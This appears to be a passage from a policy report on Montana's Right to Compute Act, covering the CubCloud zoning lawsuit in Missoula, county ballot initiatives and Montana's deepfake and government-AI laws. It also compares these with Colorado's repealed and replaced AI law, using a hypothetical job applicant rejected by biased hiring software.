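The city of Missoula has its own zoning code and took a different approach from the county. Its old rules allowed a data center that occupied less than half of a facility. CubCloud AI complied because its computers took up only about 20 percent of its space, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new rules define a data center by its use of equipment, regardless of how much floor space the equipment takes up. City staff said the change closed a "loophole," as Weiss (2026)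 reports in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*.

The Missoula city council adopted the zoning change in October 2026, according to both Weiss and Volheim's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* (2026). It was still a proposal on September 28, 2026, according to Volheim's *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code* (2026). MATR, a Montana business news site, misdates the change to 2025.

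CubCloud sued on November 4. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group based in Arizona, represents CubCloud through the Big Sky Legal Project, which has a page on the Frontier Institute's website. The Act's advocates are therefore helping to bring the first reported court test of the law.

The company says the new rules prevent it from expanding. It argues that no compelling city interest justifies them and that they are not narrowly tailored. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said the city considers data centers "the wrong type of business," according to Fairbanks. He also argued that the rules cannot be a careful response to noise, light or pollution if they cover a company like CubCloud.

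The tailoring claim looks strong if CubCloud's computers cause little disturbance, because the city could have limited noise or pollution directly, as in the decibel example. The city can reasonably defend its new definition, though, because floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effects. A small room full of powerful servers can use more electricity and need more cooling than a large room of older ones, so defining data centers by their equipment may track the harm better than the old rule did. The city's use of the definition is harder to defend, since it could have identified data centers by their equipment and then set limits on their effects.

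The extent of the city's ban is not entirely clear. Fairbanks says the change blocks data center development within the city limits, while *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (O'Neil, 2026) refers to restrictions on where data centers can locate. According to MATR, council member Kristen Jordan is preparing a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones. She would have little reason to propose one if the city had already banned them there. If some sites remain open, the city can argue that it has regulated the location of data centers and not computing itself.

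The city could also try to win without defending its rules in detail, by arguing that zoning is outside the Act, that the Act's reference to "citizens'" rights excludes companies, or that CubCloud must first prove an infringement of its property or speech rights. A ruling on any of these points would matter more to other local governments than a ruling on Missoula's ordinance. But a trial court's decision would not bind courts elsewhere in Montana, so counties might have to wait for an appeal to the state supreme court for a binding answer.

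City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the zoning change if CubCloud served it with the lawsuit, according to MATR. The city had not responded in court by November 10, and there is no reported ruling as of early December 2026.

### Ballot initiatives and Treasure County v. Edlund

Some obstacles to local regulation have nothing to do with the Act. In Yellowstone County, Solberg's group tried to bypass the commissioners with a ballot initiative, and its petition gathered more than 7,000 signatures. According to Drew, the initiative would require a company to get approval from two-thirds of registered voters before building or expanding a data center. Read literally, that requirement is close to a ban, because at 65 percent turnout a project would fail even if everyone who voted supported it.

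The county challenged the initiative because of *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent Montana Supreme Court case. Deputy County Attorney Steve Williams told the commissioners on July 7, 2026, that the court had rejected a citizen initiative to regulate wind farms because it exceeded the zoning authority granted to counties. He thought the case would probably rule out the data center initiative too. The commissioners voted unanimously to ask a judge to decide. Their lawsuit argues that the initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority," according to KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*. Solberg objected that the county was using residents' own taxes to sue her.

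If Williams is right, repealing the Right to Compute Act would not save the initiative. The decision would stay with the commissioners, who are unsure what the Act allows. Even if the initiative survived *Edlund*, it would be hard to defend under the Act, because voters could reject a quiet, efficient data center for any reason or none.

The latest known development is a second lawsuit, which Yellowstone County filed in October over a new initiative that would require the county to "immediately" disclose its employees' communications with the data center industry (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). The Act should not affect this requirement, because a disclosure rule for county staff does not restrict anyone's computing.

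Opponents had more success in Butte-Silver Bow, a combined city and county government. A local nonprofit, 406 People First, drafted an initiative there to give residents a say over data centers, according to Mountain Journal. In September 2026, the Montana Supreme Court put it back on the ballot. The county said it would comply but did not know how (Olness, 2026, *Supreme Court puts Butte's data center initiative back on the ballot*). It is unclear whether the vote went ahead in November and, if so, whether the initiative passed.

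The Butte decision does not necessarily conflict with *Edlund*. Courts often let voters decide on a measure before ruling whether it is legal. Butte-Silver Bow also has a self-government charter, which gives it broader powers than most Montana counties.

### Public opinion and the 2027 legislature

Nearly three-quarters of Montana's registered voters oppose data centers in their city or a neighboring county, according to a Montana Free Press and Rutgers University poll conducted from August 27 to September 7, 2026 (Juhlin, 2026). Democrats were the most likely to be strongly opposed, but most Republicans and independents were opposed too. The spring round of the same poll had 815 respondents and a margin of error of 4.3 points (Daily Inter Lake, 2026). A similar margin in September would still put opposition well above half.

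An earlier survey had similar results. Pollsters for the University of Montana interviewed 515 registered voters in March 2026, according to the university's *2026 Montana Statewide Survey Key Findings*. The Missoula Current reported that 70 percent expected data centers to have negative effects.

These results show that the Act can put local officials in conflict with most of their voters, though people who oppose a nearby data center may not oppose the Act itself. Supporters could also argue that legal rights are supposed to protect unpopular activities from majorities. That argument would be stronger if a court had recognized a constitutional right to compute. For now, the right depends on a statute, which voters can ask their legislators to change.

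Legislators might start with electricity prices. MATR's *Nearly 75% of Montana voters oppose new AI data centers* (2026) reports that 92 percent of voters in the September poll want the state to limit data centers' effects on those prices. Legislators plan to consider bills in 2027 that would direct the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, to protect households and small businesses. The bills would not repeal the Act or clarify whether it covers zoning. They also might not conflict with it, because charging a data center for the costs it creates does not clearly restrict its computing, and the legislature dropped fees from the Act's list of government actions.

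The Northern Plains Resource Council wants the state to go further and pause data center development for two years. The legislature could do this with less legal risk than a county, because a new statute can override the Act unless courts find a right to compute in the constitution.

Local officials are not sure the legislature will help them. Missoula County Commissioner Josh Slotnick expects AI companies to lobby in Helena, the state capital, and has urged residents to pressure legislators too, according to the Flathead Beacon. Before voting for the moratorium, he warned that the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done," Drew reported.

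## Whether narrow rules are enough: deepfakes, government AI and Colorado's alternative

In 2025, Montana's legislature made it harder for cities and counties to restrict computing, but it also passed restrictions of its own. By late April, MultiState counted eight AI bills that had passed both chambers, including the Right to Compute Act. Zolnikov himself cosponsored three of the restrictions: HB 178 on government use of AI, and HB 513 and HB 514 on fabricated voices and images.

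Colorado began with a general law rather than narrow rules. The law, passed in 2024 and since replaced, covered AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Montana has resisted general regulation only in the sense that it has no such law, which does not prove that its legislators ever voted one down.

### Deepfakes in elections

Sen. Janet Ellis, a Democrat, sponsored Senate Bill 25 at the request of an interim committee, and Gianforte signed it on May 8, 2025, according to Olness and Dietrich. The main rule is now in the Montana Legislature's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025). It bars anyone "working in an official election capacity" from paying for or sponsoring an election message that they know, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot.

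The ban applies within 60 days of the start of voting. Montana sends out absentee ballots about a month before election day, so the ban begins nearly three months before the election. The text gives no end date, but a court would surely extend the ban to election day, since it would otherwise lapse just as voting began.

"Official election capacity" has no definition. Campaigns and political committees presumably qualify, but a voter who makes a fake video at home and posts it for free probably does not.

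Under the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), a deepfake must also involve an intent to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. A flattering fake, such as a fabricated video of a candidate rescuing a child, can therefore count if it is meant to deceive voters.

Sponsors can avoid the ban by disclosing that the material has been significantly edited by AI and "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." In a video, the disclosure must stay on screen throughout and fill at least 4 percent of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least eight seconds, more than a quarter of a 30-second radio ad. The law requires the same wording for fakes made with other digital tools, so someone who used ordinary editing software would have to attach a false statement to comply.

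The exemptions cover satire and parody, news programs that acknowledge the material may be fake, broadcasters paid to air it, and online services that host other people's content.

A candidate or party can sue for an injunction, and the district court must put the case ahead of its other work if the harm is continuing. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence. A plaintiff who wins also gets legal costs, any damages they can prove and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

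The Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces the state's campaign laws, handles complaints. A first finding against a sponsor can bring civil penalties. The commissioner must refer a second finding for prosecution as a misdemeanor and a third as a felony, which carries up to two years in prison.

The objection is that this puts a state official in charge of deciding which campaign messages are deceptive, shortly before a vote. Political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection, and the US Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose protection simply because it is false. A candidate targeted by a fake can answer it with the truth. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California election deepfake law in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris.

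The preamble to Montana's deepfake law compares a deepfake to a video of someone speaking under threat, and says a fake may irreparably taint voters' opinions. On this view, a deepfake both lies about a candidate and takes control of the candidate's voice, and a denial may not undo what voters think they saw. The law also lets sponsors run any deepfake if they label it.

Montana's version is easier to defend than California's, which required labels even on parodies. It is still vulnerable because a sponsor can violate it through carelessness, and a court might find eight seconds of disclosure excessive for a short ad. The Right to Compute Act lists protection from people who knowingly distribute deepfakes as a compelling interest, but a state statute cannot determine whether these restrictions satisfy the First Amendment.

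### Sexual deepfakes and copied voices

Sen. Laura Smith's SB 413, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Creating the Crime of Disclosing Explicit Synthetic Media* (2025), covers fake nude or sexual images and videos of recognizable people. Gianforte signed it on May 12, 2025, according to Olness and Dietrich, and it took effect immediately. The offender must act knowingly or purposely, and must do one of the following:

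- disclose the material when they know, or reasonably should know, that the person shown did not consent and would suffer substantial emotional distress;
- disclose it in order to frighten, harass or injure that person;
- threaten to disclose it in order to get money or something else of value, including real sexual images.

A man who shares a fake nude of a coworker as a joke can be guilty under the first item, even if he meant her no harm. He would probably not be guilty under HB 514, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Laws Related to Violating Privacy in Communications*, because it requires a purpose to frighten, harass, injure or profit. But HB 514 covers real images as well as fabricated ones, so a blackmailer cannot avoid liability by claiming that the pictures are genuine. Rep. Jill Cohenour, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and no legislator voted against it in the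 roll calls recorded in PRIA's *Montana HB 514*.

HB 82, a broader bill on crimes against children from Republican Rep. Kathy Love, added computer-generated material to the existing offense of sexual abuse of children. It took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act codifying grooming as distinct offence and expanding child sexual abuse provisions*. It covers possession of generated material that is indistinguishable from a real minor, according to PRIA's summary, *Montana HB 82*. SB 413, by contrast, does not punish someone who makes or keeps a sexual deepfake without disclosing it or threatening to disclose it.

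| Law | Conduct | Maximum for a first offense | Maximum for a repeat offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 413, adult shown | Disclosure, or threats for gain | 1 year and $1,000 | 5 years and $10,000 |
| SB 413, person under 18 shown | Same | 10 years and $10,000 | Same |
| HB 514 | Disclosure with a harmful or profit-seeking purpose, or threats for gain | 6 months and $500 | 5 years and $25,000 |
| HB 82 | Possession of computer-generated child sexual abuse material | 10 years in prison | Not compared here |

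Free speech is a weaker objection to these laws than to SB 25, since most of them protect identifiable victims from serious harm. HB 82 is the most likely exception. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children who did not exist, partly because no real child was abused to make them. If HB 82 covers only images that are indistinguishable from real ones, Montana could reply that its law is narrower. It could also argue that the First Amendment does not protect obscene material.

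Cohenour's other bill, HB 513, is a civil law. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to the Name, Voice, and Visual Likeness* (2025) gives residents a property right in all three, which their heirs keep for 20 years after the resident dies. Since January 1, 2026, a company that knowingly uses a realistic digital copy of someone's voice in an advertisement without permission owes that person damages plus its profits. The plaintiff has to prove only the company's gross revenue, and the company must prove its expenses. News, commentary, satire and similar uses are exempt to the extent that the federal and state constitutions protect them.

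HB 513 also applies to people who distribute software, but only if they know that its primary purpose is to copy an identified person for commercial use without permission. It therefore doesn't cover distributors of a general voice-cloning program, even if some customers misuse it. This is nearly pure light-touch policy, and it rests on property rights, the same principle Zolnikov uses to defend the right to compute.

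The weakness of writing a separate law for each harm is that some cases fit none of them. Suppose a student fakes a recording of a school principal making racist remarks. The principal is not a candidate, the recording is not sexual and the student is not selling anything, so neither the four laws above nor SB 25 would apply. The principal could still sue for defamation, which has never depended on the technology used to spread a lie. Older law covers many of the gaps between narrow AI laws, at least when the victim knows what happened.

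### Limits on government AI

Rep. Braxton Mitchell's HB 178, which the Flathead Beacon misnumbered as HB 179, regulates AI more generally, but only in government. Gianforte signed it on May 5, 2025, according to Olness and Dietrich. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Limiting the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) forbids state and local bodies to use AI:

- to manipulate people's thoughts or behavior through deception, coercion or their psychological vulnerabilities;
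- to classify people in ways that result in unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact, meaning that one group fares worse even if nobody intended it;
- for a malicious purpose;
- to watch public spaces, except to find a missing, endangered or wanted person or in line with the state's law on continuous facial surveillance.

The exception for wanted people could undo much of the surveillance ban, because a system that looks for one face in a crowd has to scan the others too. The discrimination ban, by contrast, is worded too broadly. It covers disparate impacts based on any "differentiating characteristic," a term the law does not define. Read literally, it could stop a benefits agency from using AI to sort applicants by income, since that has a disparate impact on the rich. A court would probably limit the term to characteristics that civil rights law protects, such as race and sex.

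People complained from the start about the breadth of the government AI bill. Murphy reported in *Legislature dives into government use of AI* that one person testified for the bill and one against it in the House Judiciary Committee, and described a duty to disclose AI in anything the government published. The enacted law requires disclosure only for published material that no qualified official has reviewed and for AI systems that deal directly with the public, such as a chatbot on a county website. Police investigating crimes can skip the disclosure if it might endanger someone, tip off a suspect or otherwise seriously harm a case.

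HB 178 also requires human review of any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer must be a public official or employee, not a contractor's staff, and must have reasonable training in AI and the power to reject the result. The law sets no standard for the review itself, so an official who approves 200 recommendations in an hour might comply.

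Like the infrastructure duty in the Right to Compute Act, these rules have no dedicated enforcer. The bill contains no penalty and no right to sue. Someone who lost a license could perhaps ask a court to overturn the decision because the agency had skipped the review, but they would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

### What Colorado passed in 2024, and what replaced it

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Gov. Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, applied to private businesses as well. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence consequential decisions. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

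A developer was legally presumed to have used reasonable care if it gave customers the information they needed to assess the system, published a summary of its high-risk products and reported discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. A bank or employer that deployed the system needed a risk management program, an impact assessment and a yearly check for discrimination. It also had to notify people, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

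None of this ever took effect. Polis had signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it, but they could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A special session that August only delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's side on April 24, 2026, in the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law, and that a magistrate judge froze enforcement three days later.

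On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. It dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people who receive an unfavorable decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires developers to document their systems' limits and deployers to keep records for three years.

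As of December 2026, the new duties are not yet in force. They start on January 1, 2027, the same day the repeal of the 2024 law takes effect, so the old duties may technically have applied since June 30. But ArentFox Schiff treats the 2024 law as scrapped before it took effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented."

Even the January date is not quite certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by January 1, which were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for a grace period of at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The state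 had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

### One rejected applicant, several sets of rules

Suppose an AI system scores job applications and rejects everyone below a cutoff. It has learned from past hiring to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which hurts women who took time off to raise children. One such woman applies for an accounting job and gets a rejection email. The table shows which AI-specific rules would help her.

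| | Montana, private employer | Montana, state agency | Colorado, private employer, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she learn about the AI? | No duty to tell her | Perhaps not | Yes: a notice beforehand, and an explanation within 30 days of the rejection |
| Could she correct wrong data? | No | No | Yes, but not the score itself |
| Would a human review the decision? | No duty | Probably | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
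| Does the AI law ban the biased result? | No | Yes | No |
| Who enforces the AI rules? | There are none | Nobody in particular | The attorney general |

The scoring system at the private Montana company might well be a "critical" AI system under the Right to Compute Act, because it makes decisions about jobs. But the Act requires a risk policy only when such a system controls critical infrastructure, so the company would not need one to score job applications.

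The Montana agency faces stricter rules, though she might have trouble using them. HB 178 bans the disparate impact outright. But a scoring tool that runs in a back office is not clearly an "interface with the public," so the agency could argue that it doesn't have to tell her about the tool. It could also argue that no human had to review the rejection because nobody has a right to a government job. That argument is weaker, since the review requirement applies whenever a decision "could impact" a person's rights or privileges, and she has a right to be considered without discrimination.

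If a Colorado state agency rejected her, the new law might not apply. It covers job applicants, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado," which doesn't clearly describe a state agency. However, its list of covered decisions includes essential government services and public benefits, which suggests that legislators meant to cover at least some public bodies.

Colorado's human review, when it applies, is more demanding than Montana's. The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output. But Montana's review is supposed to happen without anyone asking for it, which is better for an applicant who does not know AI was involved.

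### The civil rights reply

Supporters of narrow rules can point out that in either state, the applicant usually has a remedy already. Federal civil rights law forbids hiring practices that put women at an unjustified disadvantage, whether a manager or a machine applies them, and it covers state agencies and private employers with at least 15 employees. State laws against employment discrimination apply too. A separate AI law would then add paperwork without banning any discrimination that is now legal. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many people in the technology industry feared that Colorado's 2024 requirements would make companies avoid the state.

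Colorado has partly accepted this argument. SB 26-189 relies on existing law to ban discrimination and provides that using an automated system is no defense. It also voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto its supplier or customer.

The problem with the reply is that an applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can sue over it. She sees only her own rejection email, but the pattern is visible only in the scores of hundreds of applicants, which the employer has. Narrow laws suit deepfakes better than hiring software because the victim of a deepfake usually finds out when other people see it.

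The 2024 Colorado law tried to solve this by making deployers look for the pattern themselves. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." In October 2026, EPIC and two consumer groups asked the attorney general for stronger rules. Applicants will at least learn from the remaining notices that software was involved, but not that it marks down mothers.

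Defenders of the lighter approach could answer that employers have a reason to test their software anyway, because they can be liable for a disparate impact they never intended. They do, but they also have a reason not to test, since a test that finds bias is evidence for a plaintiff. The incentive to test has probably also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. That leaves more of these cases to applicants with the money and patience to sue.

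Enforcement in Colorado may be limited too. Companies can face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff, but until 2030 they generally get 60 days to fix a problem first if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. Private citizens cannot sue under the new law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

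A Montana city that wanted to do more could face a challenge under the Right to Compute Act. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. If Billings copied that ordinance, an employer could argue that it restricts the use of its computers and ask a court to apply strict scrutiny. Billings would have a good argument that preventing discrimination is a compelling interest, even though the Act does not list it. The city would find it harder to show that a milder requirement, such as a notice to applicants, would not be enough.
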